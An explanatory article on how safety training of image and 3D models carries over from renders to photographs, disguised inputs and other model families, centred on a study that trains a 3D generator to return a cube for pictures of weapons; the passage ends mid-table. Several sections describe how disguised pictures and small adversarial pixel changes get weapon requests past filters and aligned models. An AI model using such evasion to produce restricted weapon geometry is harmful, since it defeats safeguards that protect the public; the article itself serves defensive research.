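# Generalisation gaps in model-level safety alignment: from rendered images to real photographs, disguised inputs and other model families

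## What it means for safety training to carry over

Model-level safety alignment means changing an AI model itself to prevent harmful outputs. Developers can alter the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. They make these changes using a limited set of examples, but users also send inputs that are not in that set. Safety training carries over, or generalises, when it works on those inputs too. The generalisation gap is the difference between how well it works on inputs or models like those the developers used and how well it works on others.

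A knuckle duster is a metal weapon that fits over the fist, with a hole for each finger. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* that China, Germany and several US states ban or control it. Three pictures of one could look very different. A 3D render might show it grey and evenly lit on a white background. A phone photo might show it on a kitchen table, slightly out of focus and half behind a mug. A third picture might show it in gold, engraved and set with stones, so that it looks like jewellery. The finger holes and the striking edge are the same in all three. A model that has learned to refuse the render may or may not refuse the other two.

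A rendered image is a picture that software computes from a 3D model or lays out itself, such as typed text saved as an image. A generated image comes from an AI image generator, and a real photograph comes from a camera pointed at a physical scene. A disguised input, such as the jewellery version, still contains the harmful content, but its appearance or wording looks harmless. Such inputs are called "semantically camouflaged" in some papers. A model's input distribution is the kinds of input it receives and how often each occurs. A folder of renders and a stream of phone photos are different distributions even if every picture in both shows a knuckle duster.

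### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can sit before, inside or after the model. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's free moderation model, a stand-alone filter that takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.

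Products often stack several layers of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request against policy before the image generator receives it, and a separate monitor checks the generator's text and image inputs and the finished picture. When OpenAI tests the whole stack with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, it separately counts safe pictures, attempts that moderation blocked and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. Blocked attempts and safe pictures both protect the user, but only safe pictures can be evidence about the generator.

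Some defences don't fit neatly into any of the three positions. *SHIELD* (2025) and *Agentic Moderation* (2025), both about models that take pictures and text, put input and output filters in one category and model-level alignment in another. They add two more categories, neither of which changes what the model has learned. One is the system safety prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies the user's request. The other is output suppression, which acts during generation, for instance by filtering individual words or picking the best of several drafts.

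The model's own safety training matters in practice because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without the filters on the developer's server. The safety training comes with the model because it is in the weights, but it is not permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can undo earlier safety training and delete the code meant to prevent harmful uses. Many filters are trained classifiers, so they have generalisation gaps too, but a developer can update or replace a filter without changing the model.

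### Four ways of changing a model

The most direct method is fine-tuning on refusals. Developers collect dangerous requests, write a refusal for each, and continue training the model until it refuses by itself. They mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model does not start refusing everything. VLGuard is a well-known dataset for doing this with vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts those into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

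Training can update different parts of a model in stages. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) add a second projector that detects signs of risk, trainable tokens that mark visual input as safe or unsafe, and a classifier for the type and level of danger. They first train these additions with the original model frozen, then freeze the additions and train the language model to use them.

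Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and the model learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's comparisons are used to train a reward model, which scores the answers of the model being trained. In a variant, another AI makes the comparisons instead of people. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In safety training, if a request showed a photo of a knuckle duster and asked "how do I cast one of these?", the preferred answer would be a refusal or some harmless reply.

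Unlearning uses a forget set, the examples on which a behaviour should disappear, and a retain set, the examples on which normal behaviour should survive. Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, write the goal as a sum for training to minimise:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the unwanted behaviour weakens, the retain loss rises when ordinary performance suffers, and λ sets how much weight ordinary performance gets. Developers can build the forget loss in several ways. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses a method that pushes the weights away from the old answers and trains the model on mismatched answers to the same inputs, while ordinary training continues on the retain set. Another option is to redirect the output to something neutral, as when a 3D generator is trained to return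 a plain cube for a picture of a weapon.

Whether this counts as machine unlearning is disputed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. Teaching a model to refuse bomb-making questions does not meet that definition, and they class it as alignment or suppression. The distinction matters for generalisation because a model that matched the retrained one would match it on every input, including both renders and photographs, while teaching a model new outputs for a list of inputs does not guarantee how it will respond to others.

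The remaining method leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, start with harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They record the activations at a given layer for the last token of each prompt, average each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to length one, the result is a vector *d*, the safety direction (they call it a refusal direction). In its simplest form, the intervention replaces an activation *h* with

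*h* + α (*h* · *d*) *d*

where *h* · *d* measures how far the activation already points towards refusal and α sets the strength. An activation that leans towards refusal moves further that way, and one that leans away moves towards answering. The method is cheap and needs no retraining, but *d* still depends on the prompts that went into the two averages.

### What can change between training and use

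Five changes come up repeatedly in research on the subject. The knuckle duster can illustrate all of them.

| Change | What the developers used | What comes later | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered to photographed | A render on a white background | A phone photo on a kitchen table | The object |
| Photographed to generated | Phone photos | A picture from an AI image generator | The kind of object and a realistic look |
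| Text to image | A typed request for help making one | A photo of one with the words "how do I make this?" | The meaning of the request |
| Plain to disguised | The bare weapon | The weapon as engraved gold jewellery | The finger holes and striking edge |
| One model family to another | A model from one developer | A model with another design and training recipe | The inputs |

Photographs differ from renders in more than the object's surface. They can have clutter, odd angles, poor light and sensor noise. A model may also have learned to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes an input harmful. If every weapon in the training set sits on a white background and every harmless object is in a furnished room, the model can classify every training example correctly from the background alone.

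Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that makers of classifiers that detect child sexual abuse imagery could report performance on photographic and AI-generated material separately. Tests can easily lump the two together because they can look alike to a person.

Researchers can test a case between text and ordinary images by typing a dangerous request, saving it as a picture and giving the model the picture. The words stay the same and only the input format changes, so a failure cannot come from difficulty recognising an object.

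Disguised inputs are difficult to handle because some harmless items closely resemble harmful ones. Researchers call these items hard negatives, such as a toy gun or, in this case, a chunky costume ring that spans four fingers. A model that learns to ignore gold and gemstones may catch a weapon disguised as jewellery but also refuse the ring.

Moving to another model is a different sort of change, since the inputs can stay the same. A model family is a group of models that share a developer, an internal design (the architecture) and usually a training recipe. "Transfer" can mean that developers repeat the same training, with the same data, on a new model, or that they try to carry over a finished product, such as a safety direction. The second is harder because a direction is a list of numbers in one model's activations, and another model may have activations of a different length or use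 the same positions for something else.

In practice, several changes often occur together. A phone photo of the jewelled knuckle duster differs from the plain render in both medium and disguise, so if a model trained on renders fails on the photo, that failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

### Why developers train on synthetic images

Training on real photographs could reduce the risk of a mismatch, but photographs of harmful subjects are hard to get. D'Incà and colleagues point out that unsafe training data combining pictures and text are substantially harder to collect than unsafe text. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military datasets are often small and sensitive because they show rare events or restricted equipment. Landmines and similar objects, the subject of *Diffuse the object, keep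 its label* (2026), can be dangerous to photograph. Possessing child sexual abuse imagery is a crime, which limits who can build or test a classifier for it.

Someone also has to label the unsafe images that are found, which is slow and unpleasant work. Liu, Nie and colleagues gathered such images from various sources and labelled them by combining the output of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, with human annotation and checking.

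Rendering software places the object in the scene, so it already has the object's identity, position and angle, and the label is exact and free. Developers can also turn the object, move the light or swap the background. A single 3D model of a knuckle duster, rendered from 24 angles, gives 24 labelled pictures. *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training* (2025) describes renders from a game engine as a nearly unlimited, reproducible and cheap source of training data. However, renders lack realism. Without a lot of work by an artist, they tend to have flat textures, uniform shading and no sensor noise.

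Generated images can pass for photographs, but a generator that turns a prompt into a picture does not normally report where the object is or how it is oriented. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) used a separate detection model to label its generated pictures, and acknowledges that such labels often vary in quality. Hybrid methods use a renderer for the shape and lighting and an image generator to add a realistic surface. Most of this literature is about training object detectors, which find an object and draw a box around it. Safety training often needs only a coarser label, harmful or harmless, so exact boxes matter less, but it faces the same shortage of photographs.

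### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual score for a safeguard is the attack success rate, with lower rates being safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases or another AI model. Attacks here include unaltered harmful requests, such as the plain phone photo of a knuckle duster.

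A model can avoid all unsafe outputs by refusing everything, so evaluations also need the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or spoils. A 3D generator cannot refuse in words, so spoiling means returning a cube or a broken shape when the user sent a picture of a chair. The over-refusal rate is just as uninformative alone, since a model with no safeguards scores a perfect zero on it. D'Incà and colleagues therefore define a safe model as one that refuses unsafe queries and correctly answers safe ones. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents facing manipulation and fraud, includes models that resist most attacks but also refuse many requests already verified as legitimate.

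A model can also respond safely to a harmful request without refusing. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates stock refusals from replies that engage with a request in a harmless way. Shown the knuckle duster and asked how to make one, a model might explain that it is an illegal weapon in many places and say nothing more. A judge that checks only for phrases like "I am sorry" would miss that this answer is safe.

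Safety training generalises only if both the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless inputs stay low on new kinds of input. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on renders gives a harmful output for 5 in 100 rendered weapons and refuses 5 in 100 harmless renders. On phone photos, it still gives a harmful output for 5 in 100 weapons but refuses 60 in 100 harmless objects. The attack success rate shows no gap, even though the model is much worse at telling weapons from harmless objects in photos. The refusal rate also depends on which harmless objects are tested, because a chair is easier to tell from a weapon than the four-finger costume ring is.

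## Training a 3D generator to answer weapons with a cube

An image-to-3D generator takes a picture of an object and returns a 3D model of it, including the sides the picture doesn't show. Game studios and animators can use these models as props, and anyone with a consumer 3D printer can print them. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published a study of what these generators produce when the picture shows a weapon or another restricted object. They also tried several safeguards, including one that changes the generator itself.

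They started with 114 pictures, which they call prototypes. Some show weapons that are dangerous because of their shape, such as knuckle dusters and spikes. Others show objects that matter because they fit something else, such as firearm components, lock-opening keys and housings for card skimmers. The rest show guns, including toy and science-fiction ones, whose replicas could pass for real guns. The researchers then made 943 more pictures from the prototypes: 456 from new viewpoints, 405 with blur, noise or missing patches, and 82 with the object disguised.

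The study covers four open-weight generators (Hunyuan3D-2, TripoSG, Trellis-1 and Trellis-2) and two commercial services. Two vision-language models scored each result from 1 to 5 for how much of the dangerous geometry it kept. A 3 means the shape and proportions are right but fine edges and slots are blurred. On the prototypes, average scores ranged from 2.86 for Trellis-1 to 3.36 for VAST-3D, one of the commercial services. Five people also rated 240 of the results, and their ratings of the dangerous features agreed moderately with the automatic ones (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.59). Commercial moderation blocked only three requests (0.28%), all of which used degraded pictures.

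### Two ways to build a shape from a picture

These generators use two networks. The first, an autoencoder, learns to compress 3D shapes into lists of numbers and to restore them. The second learns to produce the compressed version from a picture, and the autoencoder turns that version into a shape. The generators in the study differ in how they represent the compressed shape.

Hunyuan3D-2 and TripoSG represent a shape as a set of vectors, a format that comes from *3DShape2VecSet* (2023). *Hunyuan3D 2.0* (2025) describes Tencent's version. The encoder samples points from an object's surface and compresses them into at most 3,072 vectors. No vector belongs to a fixed place in space, so the set as a whole determines where the surface lies. For any point in space, the decoder estimates the distance to the surface, with opposite signs inside and outside the object, and a standard algorithm then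 draws the surface where the distance is zero. *Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) describes the same arrangement for Hunyuan3D 2.1, the version that Liu and colleagues cite but label Hunyuan3D-2 in their tables.

The second network learns by a method called flow matching. Let *x*₀ be random noise and *x*₁ the compressed version of the correct shape. Training mixes the two in varying proportions, with *t* between 0 and 1:

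*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

It then adjusts the network *u* to make the following quantity small on average:

‖*u*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖²

Here *c* stands for the features of the input picture, which come from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Before encoding, the software cuts out the object, centres it, resizes it and fills the background with white. The network learns which way to move from any mixture towards the finished shape, so in use it can start from pure noise and get there in small steps.

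Trellis-1, described in *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024), generates an object in two stages on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, called voxels. The first network selects the voxels that the object's surface passes through, on average about 20,000 of the 262,144. The second network attaches a vector of local detail to each selected voxel without changing the selection. A user can therefore keep the first stage's result and rerun the second with a different prompt to give the same coarse shape a new surface.

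Trellis-2 keeps this order. One network lays out the voxels, a second adds the geometry inside them, and a third adds materials such as metal or glass (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation*).

### The training data and the tests

For the forget set, Liu and colleagues took 200 harmful 3D models, 100 from the commercial service Hunyuan3D-3 and 100 from Trellis-2. They rendered each model from 24 angles on a white background and paired each of the resulting 4,800 pictures with a plain cube. The retain set consists of 6,000 pictures, showing 24 views each of 250 harmless objects from Trellis-500K, the collection of 3D assets used to train Trellis-1.

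This changes only one term in the formula above. When the picture shows a knuckle duster, *c* still describes the knuckle duster, but *x*₁ is now the compressed cube.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining the whole network. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix *W* and adds a trainable correction *BA*, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 16 has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. They added these corrections, called adapters, to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. Such a small correction should leave most of the generator's other abilities intact, although that depends on the training.

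The tests on harmful inputs used the 114 prototypes and the 82 disguised pictures. An image generator made the disguises by keeping each object's outline but changing its material and colours and giving it an apparently harmless purpose, so a knuckle duster might look like a pendant. The researchers discarded poor results by hand. In the tests, a vision-language model judged whether the 3D generator had returned a neutral cube. This is a strict test, since even a harmless pendant with no finger holes would count as a failure.

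For harmless inputs, including hard negatives such as toy guns and decorative necklaces, they compared the surface of the generated shape with that of a reference shape. Precision *P* is the share of points on the generated surface that lie within 0.005 units of the reference, and recall *R* is the share of points on the reference that lie equally close to the generated surface. The score combines them:

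F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A cube in place of a chair would score close to zero.

Toy guns appear both among the harmful prototypes, to test whether a generator would make them look real, and among the hard negatives. Liu and colleagues removed toy and science-fiction guns from the harmful class when they trained an input filter, but they don't mention doing so for the cube test. If the toys stayed in, turning a toy gun into a cube counted as a success in the harmful set and a failure among the hard negatives.

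### Collapse and recovery on Hunyuan3D-2

Within 2,500 steps of training Hunyuan3D-2, safety on the prototypes rose sharply, but the quality of harmless shapes collapsed. Between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, that quality gradually recovered while safety stayed high. The balance between the two was fairly stable from about 10,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the collapse. The adapters may have first learned to push nearly every picture towards a cube, and only later learned from the retain set which pictures to leave alone.

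The recovery also had errors. The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate of over 30% on ambiguous pairs of harmful and harmless objects, apparently for both the aligned generator and the filter on finished shapes. The paper gives no separate percentage for the generator.

Disguised pictures remained less safe than the prototypes at every checkpoint. This gap appears only in a plot, as a tail attached to each checkpoint. The text calls it "non-negligible" but gives no percentages. Before the cube training, Hunyuan3D-2 built about equally dangerous shapes from original and disguised pictures, with no statistically significant difference, though this comparison left out toy and science-fiction guns. The disguises themselves had therefore done little to make the shapes safer, and correcting for the starting level would probably not remove the gap.

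The disguise may not be the only cause, however. Every disguised picture came from an AI image generator, while the prototypes were mostly photographs and illustrations, so the medium changed along with the object's appearance. The benchmark's 456 pictures from new viewpoints could serve as a control, because they also came from an image generator but had no disguise. Liu and colleagues report no results for the aligned model on them. If it had also done worse on those pictures, the medium or the viewpoint would have been a more likely cause.

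The number of pictures also limits the plot's precision. With 82 disguised pictures, a measured safety rate of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The lag appears at every checkpoint, which makes pure noise less likely, but every checkpoint used the same pictures, so the results are not independent.

### The same training on Trellis

The training failed on Trellis. Adapters in the second stage produced no cubes. Those in the first stage affected the shape, but even at moderate strength they broke harmless objects into fragments. Liu and colleagues found no setting that both improved safety and kept the generator useful.

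The design of Trellis explains the second-stage result. The first network has already set the voxels of a knuckle duster, including the finger holes, before the second network starts. The second network can change the surface detail, but it cannot fill in the holes or square off the outline. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which uses Trellis-1 for a different purpose, also reports that changes to the second network mostly affect texture and barely alter the geometry.

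Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz (2026), in *STAGE*, measured the same division on the text-prompted version of Trellis-1. They edited the model's weights to replace one everyday concept with another, such as a cube with a sphere or a chair with a teddy bear. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines how completely the old concept disappears with how well other concepts survive, and failure on either measure reduces it to zero.

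| Concept to replace | First stage edited | Second stage edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, such as cube | 77.7 | 0.0 | 77.2 |
| Object, such as chair | 66.7 | 2.7 | 67.7 |
| Material, such as wood | 31.4 | 56.4 | 72.9 |

Second-stage edits had almost no effect on shapes and objects, just as in the cube training. Materials were the exception, which makes sense because the second stage produces most of the surface's appearance. Replacing a weapon with a cube changes the shape, so a safeguard for Trellis has to edit the first stage.

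The breakage there is harder to explain. The first stage ends in a yes-or-no decision for each voxel, and a partly learned tendency to produce cubes might remove some voxels from a chair and add stray ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues do not test this or any other explanation.

Editing can leave harmless shapes largely intact, though. When Dziekan and colleagues edited only the first stage to replace a shape, their measure of how well other shapes survived averaged 0.91, where 1 means no loss. Their method restricts the edit to 16 of the 768 dimensions the text encoder uses to represent a prompt, and it penalises any shift in the encoding of prompts that should keep their meaning. When they edited both stages to replace whole objects, the average fell to 0.61, and it was below 0.5 for two of the five objects they tried to remove.

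These were everyday concepts in text prompts, and a weapon in a picture may be much harder to isolate. Still, the comparison suggests that the training method was at least part of the problem. Liu and colleagues showed that their recipe did not carry over to Trellis, but this does not rule out that some other change to Trellis's weights could work.

### Adding filters before and after the generator

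The study also tested four existing image moderators as input filters. They were designed mainly for more conventional harmful pictures, such as sexual content, and caught between 0% and 27.3% of the dangerous objects. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a general-purpose image model, using a dataset of 2,135 pictures split between training and testing, 759 of which showed dangerous objects. The new filter caught 87.0% of the dangerous pictures and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the hard negatives.

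Disguises got past the new filter mainly when the object was a gun. Colour or markings can be the only difference between a toy and a realistic replica. Disguises had little effect on the filter for knuckle dusters and components, probably because the telltale shape was still visible. Tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier had a larger effect on components, lowering the filter's success rate from about 0.9 to 0.7.

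The best output filter, which checked the finished 3D shape, reused TripoSG's encoder. It classified more than 85% of all test objects correctly, but only 67.3% of the hard negatives, which were harmless lookalikes. A much simpler method, which summarises a shape by the distances between random pairs of points on its surface, classified 87.6% of the hard negatives correctly.

They then chained the safeguards together and tested them on prototypes, disguised pictures and pictures with misleading pixel changes, along with harmless inputs. The results were as follows:

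| Safeguards in use | Harmful requests that still got through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Input filter | About 30% | About 4% |
| Input filter and cube training | Below 5% | About 11% |
| Input filter, cube training and output filter | Below 1% | 11% |
| Input filter and output filter only | About 6% | – |

The last row shows the option for generators such as Trellis, where the cube training was unusable. For Hunyuan3D-2, the table also shows roughly what the cube training added. Of the requests that had passed the input filter, it stopped at least five in six harmful ones and about 7 in every 96 harmless ones. Many disguised requests pass the filter, so the aligned generator must have handled many of those correctly, but the table does not separate the types of input.

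Liu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 11% both after the second safeguard and for all three, although the output filter makes mistakes of its own. They suggest that, because of those mistakes, developers with an aligned generator could make the output filter optional. Either the extra false positives were too few to change the rounded figure, or one of the figures excludes them.

The figure below 1% may also be a best case. The input filter's training material came from the prototypes and their variants, and the output filter's came from shapes that generators produced during the same study. Liu and colleagues do not state that the combined test excluded all of this material. If it included some, part of the result reflects examples the filters had already seen. The 100% in the first row also seems to count every harmful request as a success for the user. Hunyuan3D-2 averaged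 only 3.02 out of 5 on the prototypes before any safeguard, so some requests would have produced poor copies anyway.

### From white-background renders to photographs

The cube training used renders, while Liu and colleagues describe the test pictures as real photographs. Safety on the prototypes was still high for Hunyuan3D-2. The study therefore contains no evidence that the training fails on photographs. If anything, it suggests that the training carries over to them, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the test pictures really differed from the renders.

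Only about 40% of the prototypes, or about 46 of the 114, were real-world images. These came from Google Images and Reddit and often had clutter, poor light and odd camera angles. Roughly another 30% were shop and studio pictures on clean white backgrounds, fairly close to the training renders. The remaining 30% were illustrations, including drawings and computer renderings. Safety results are not broken down by group, so the aligned model could have done worse on the Reddit photos than on the studio shots without this being obvious from the overall score.

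The software also removed the background from every prototype before the generator received it. A phone photo of a knuckle duster on a kitchen table became a cut-out of the knuckle duster. This eliminates one of the largest differences between a photograph and a render, though uneven lighting, camera noise and partly hidden objects remain. Background removal is a standard step in Hunyuan3D-2, so it should help a safeguard in ordinary use as well. However, the result provides little evidence about models that take in the whole scene.

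The researchers could not measure a gap between renders and photographs because they had no safety score on renders of objects outside the forget set. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model returned cubes for 90% of the prototypes. There would be no gap if it also returned cubes for 90% of new renders, but a gap of 9 points if it did so for 99%, and we can't tell which is true from the prototype score alone.

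Some of the test objects may not have been new to the model. Liu and colleagues do not state which pictures they used to generate the 200 harmful shapes in the forget set. Both source generators had processed the prototypes earlier in the study, and reusing those outputs would have been convenient. If Liu and colleagues reused them, the model may have trained on a reconstruction of the same knuckle duster that later appeared in the test photo. No picture would have been in both sets, as they correctly point out, but the test would have checked whether the model recognises a familiar object in a different medium, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one.

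There is some reason to expect safety training on renders to carry over to photographs in this kind of system, because Trellis-1 and Trellis-2 learned to build shapes from rendered pictures and still work on photographs. A safeguard that relies on the same image features could carry over for the same reason. However, *Hunyuan3D 2.0* reports that its texture model could drift towards the look of rendered training images, and that freezing the weights of one branch prevented this and markedly improved results on real-world pictures. Safety training on thousands of renders could, in principle, cause a similar drift and harm the model's work on harmless photographs.

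The study's quality score, F1, is not well suited to detecting that because it needs a reference shape, which ordinary photographs lack. Liu and colleagues do not explain where the reference shapes for pictures of harmless objects came from, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery after 10,000 steps applies to photographs.

### Generated weapons and curated furniture

The forget and retain sets differed in where their objects came from as well as in how dangerous they were. All 200 harmful shapes came from AI generators, while the 250 harmless ones came from Trellis-500K, which consists largely of objects that people designed or scanned, including furniture. Xiang and colleagues had filtered that collection with a model that rates visual appeal, removing many objects with little texture or very simple geometry.

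The adapters may therefore have learned a shortcut, partly treating signs of AI generation as signs of danger. This is an inference from the data, and Liu and colleagues did not test it. *Who Generated This 3D Asset?* (2026) found that each of the 22 generators it examined left stable fingerprints in its geometry and in the fine patterns of its renders. The adapters could also have relied on differences in texture and polish between the two sets.

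The prototype results count against the strongest version of this idea. Photographs of real knuckle dusters carry no generator's fingerprint, yet the aligned Hunyuan3D-2 mostly returned a cube for them, so it must have learned something about the objects themselves. A weaker version could still be true, in which the shortcut helps during training and causes errors on harmless inputs. For example, the model might return a cube for a render of an AI-generated teapot. Rendering a few hundred harmless AI-generated objects and counting the cubes would settle this with little effort. Adding such objects to the retain set would remove the incentive to learn the shortcut.

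The retain set is also weak because, as described, it contains ordinary harmless objects and does not deliberately include toy guns or chunky rings. This may have contributed to the high false-positive rate on ambiguous pairs.

### Whether TripoSG would respond like Hunyuan3D-2

Liu and colleagues ran the cube training on only one of the two open generators that use vector sets. They argue that the findings transfer to the other, TripoSG, because it has a similar encoder and is also trained with flow matching, but they did not test this.

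The two models are similar. *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025) names TripoSG as an inspiration for its transformer design, and *TripoSG* (2025) trains its model with rectified flow, a closely related straight-path method. Neither model fixes a set of voxels before generating the rest of the shape, so the problem that ruined the second-stage training on Trellis should not arise.

The paper's output filters give a reason for caution about whether the cube training would transfer to TripoSG. The best filter it compared was built on TripoSG's encoder, while one built on Hunyuan3D-2's encoder missed many harmful shapes. The same kind of classifier could therefore separate harmful from harmless shapes much more easily in TripoSG's vectors than in Hunyuan3D-2's. This doesn't predict that the cube training would fail on TripoSG, because the filters were tested on finished shapes, whereas the training changes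 the network that produces shapes from a picture. Clearer separation might even make the training easier. But the result shows that two encoders of the same general type can organise dangerous shapes quite differently, so a claim of transfer between them needs a training run on TripoSG.

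## How the gap is measured

A generalisation gap is the difference between two effects, so researchers need four safety rates to measure one. Let *D* stand for a kind of harmful input, such as renders of weapons. If *s*₀(*D*) is the share of safe outputs before the intervention and *s*(*D*) is the share afterwards, the effect on that kind of input is

*e*(*D*) = *s*(*D*) − *s*₀(*D*)

and the gap is

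gap = *e*(familiar) − *e*(new)

Familiar inputs are the kind developers used in training. The gap is positive when the intervention achieved less on the new kind of input than on the familiar kind, and negative when it achieved more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers train a 3D generator on renders and then test it on photographs:

| | Renders (familiar) | Photographs (new) | Difference |
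|---|---|---|---|
| Safe before training | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
| Safe after training | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Effect | 85 points | 40 points | 45 points |
| Share of failures removed | 94.4% | 66.7% | 27.8 points |

The final scores differ by 15 points, but the gap is 45 points. Photographs might start at 40% because the untreated generator often fails to copy a weapon from a cluttered picture. Those failed copies are harmless, but not because of the safety training.

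Photographs also had less room to improve. The last row allows for this by dividing each effect by the share of unsafe outputs at the start. The choice of scale can reverse the result. If the share of safe outputs rose from 10% to 90% on renders and from 50% to 98% on photographs, the effect by subtraction would be 32 points larger on renders, but training would have removed 96% of the failures on photographs and only 89% on renders. Readers can do both calculations if a study publishes all four rates.

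The gap is simpler to measure with the cube test used by Liu and colleagues. An untreated generator almost never returns a cube for a weapon, so *s*₀ is close to zero for every kind of picture, and the gap is the difference between the final scores.

### Matched and unmatched comparisons

In a matched design, researchers present the same object or request in several ways. They can instead compare scores from separate benchmarks, but then the content, difficulty and wording may also differ, not just the presentation.

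In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image safety classifiers on real-world and AI-generated pictures. They used the same 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Annotators could not classify 13% of the LAION-5B pictures and 29% of the Lexica ones. Of the rest, 36% of the LAION-5B pictures and 44% of the Lexica ones were unsafe. This difference in the share of unsafe pictures can by itself change a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones in both sets would score 0.74 on LAION-5B and 0.78 on Lexica.

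*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains both kinds of comparison. It presents harmful content as a picture, as typed keywords saved as an image, and as the picture stacked above the keywords. There are 16,480 examples of each, so the three presentations are fairly well matched, although keywords leave out some of a picture's detail. Another part of the benchmark pairs a harmful written request with a harmless picture. That part draws on different sources, so a difference in results between it and the picture-based part could come from the content.

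Presentations also need to be equally legible. If the typed text is too garbled for a model to read, the model may give a safe answer for that reason alone. At least two people reviewed each of the 145,440 candidates for *Lingua-SafetyBench*. The team discarded 45,000 and corrected another 18,563.

Matching can be stricter when only the input format changes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent vision-language models the same text and varied only the attached image. They also ran both sides of each comparison at the same time, because the models' answers varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. One model's refusal rate without an image was 51%, 54% and 53% on three occasions.

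For physical objects, researchers could photograph a knuckle duster, scan it and render the scan from the same angle. Repeating this with a jewelled version would give four pictures, enough to separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the disguise. Suppose the trained model responds safely to 95% of plain renders, 90% of plain photographs, 70% of jewelled renders and 40% of jewelled photographs. Switching from renders to photographs then lowers the safe response rate by 5 points for plain weapons and 30 points for jewelled ones, so the two changes together reduce safety by more than the sum of their separate effects.

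### Controls

A sound study also needs four controls:

- Researchers should test new inputs of the training kind, such as renders of weapons that were not in the forget set. Liu and colleagues had no such test set. New angles on a training object are not enough, because the model may recognise the object.
- They should run the untreated model on both the familiar and the new inputs. Otherwise, they cannot tell how much of a safety score the training produced.
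- They should include hard negatives in both presentations, such as a toy gun as a render and as a photograph, to catch a model that treats every photograph as dangerous.
- They should train at least one more copy with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples.

Training an extra copy of the model matters because even a very large test set gives a precise measurement of only one trained model. If three copies had gaps of 45, 20 and 38 points, the first figure would be a poor estimate of the gap the training method typically produces, however many photographs the researchers had used.

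### Sampling error

For a measured rate *p* on *n* independent inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the 82 disguised pictures in the image-to-3D study, this gives a margin of about 11 points either way when the rate is near 50%. The real margin was probably wider, because Liu and colleagues produced up to three disguised versions of each original picture, and three versions of one knuckle duster provide less information than pictures of three different weapons.

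A gap is less certain than a single rate because it combines four rates. With 100 pictures of each kind, the 45-point gap in the table would have a margin of error of about 14 points if the four measurements were independent. Researchers would need about 830 pictures of each kind to reduce that margin to 5 points.

The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 82 pictures produced a harmful output, it would give a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Wilson interval, which in this case would run from 0% to about 4.5%.

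Matched designs allow paired tests, which can detect smaller differences. Suppose a model is safe on 60 of 100 weapons shown as renders and on 50 of 100 shown as photographs. If these were two separate sets of weapons, the difference could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.16). If the weapons were the same, the results might look like this:

| | Safe as a photograph | Unsafe as a photograph |
|---|---|---|
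| Safe as a render | 48 | 12 |
| Unsafe as a render | 2 | 38 |

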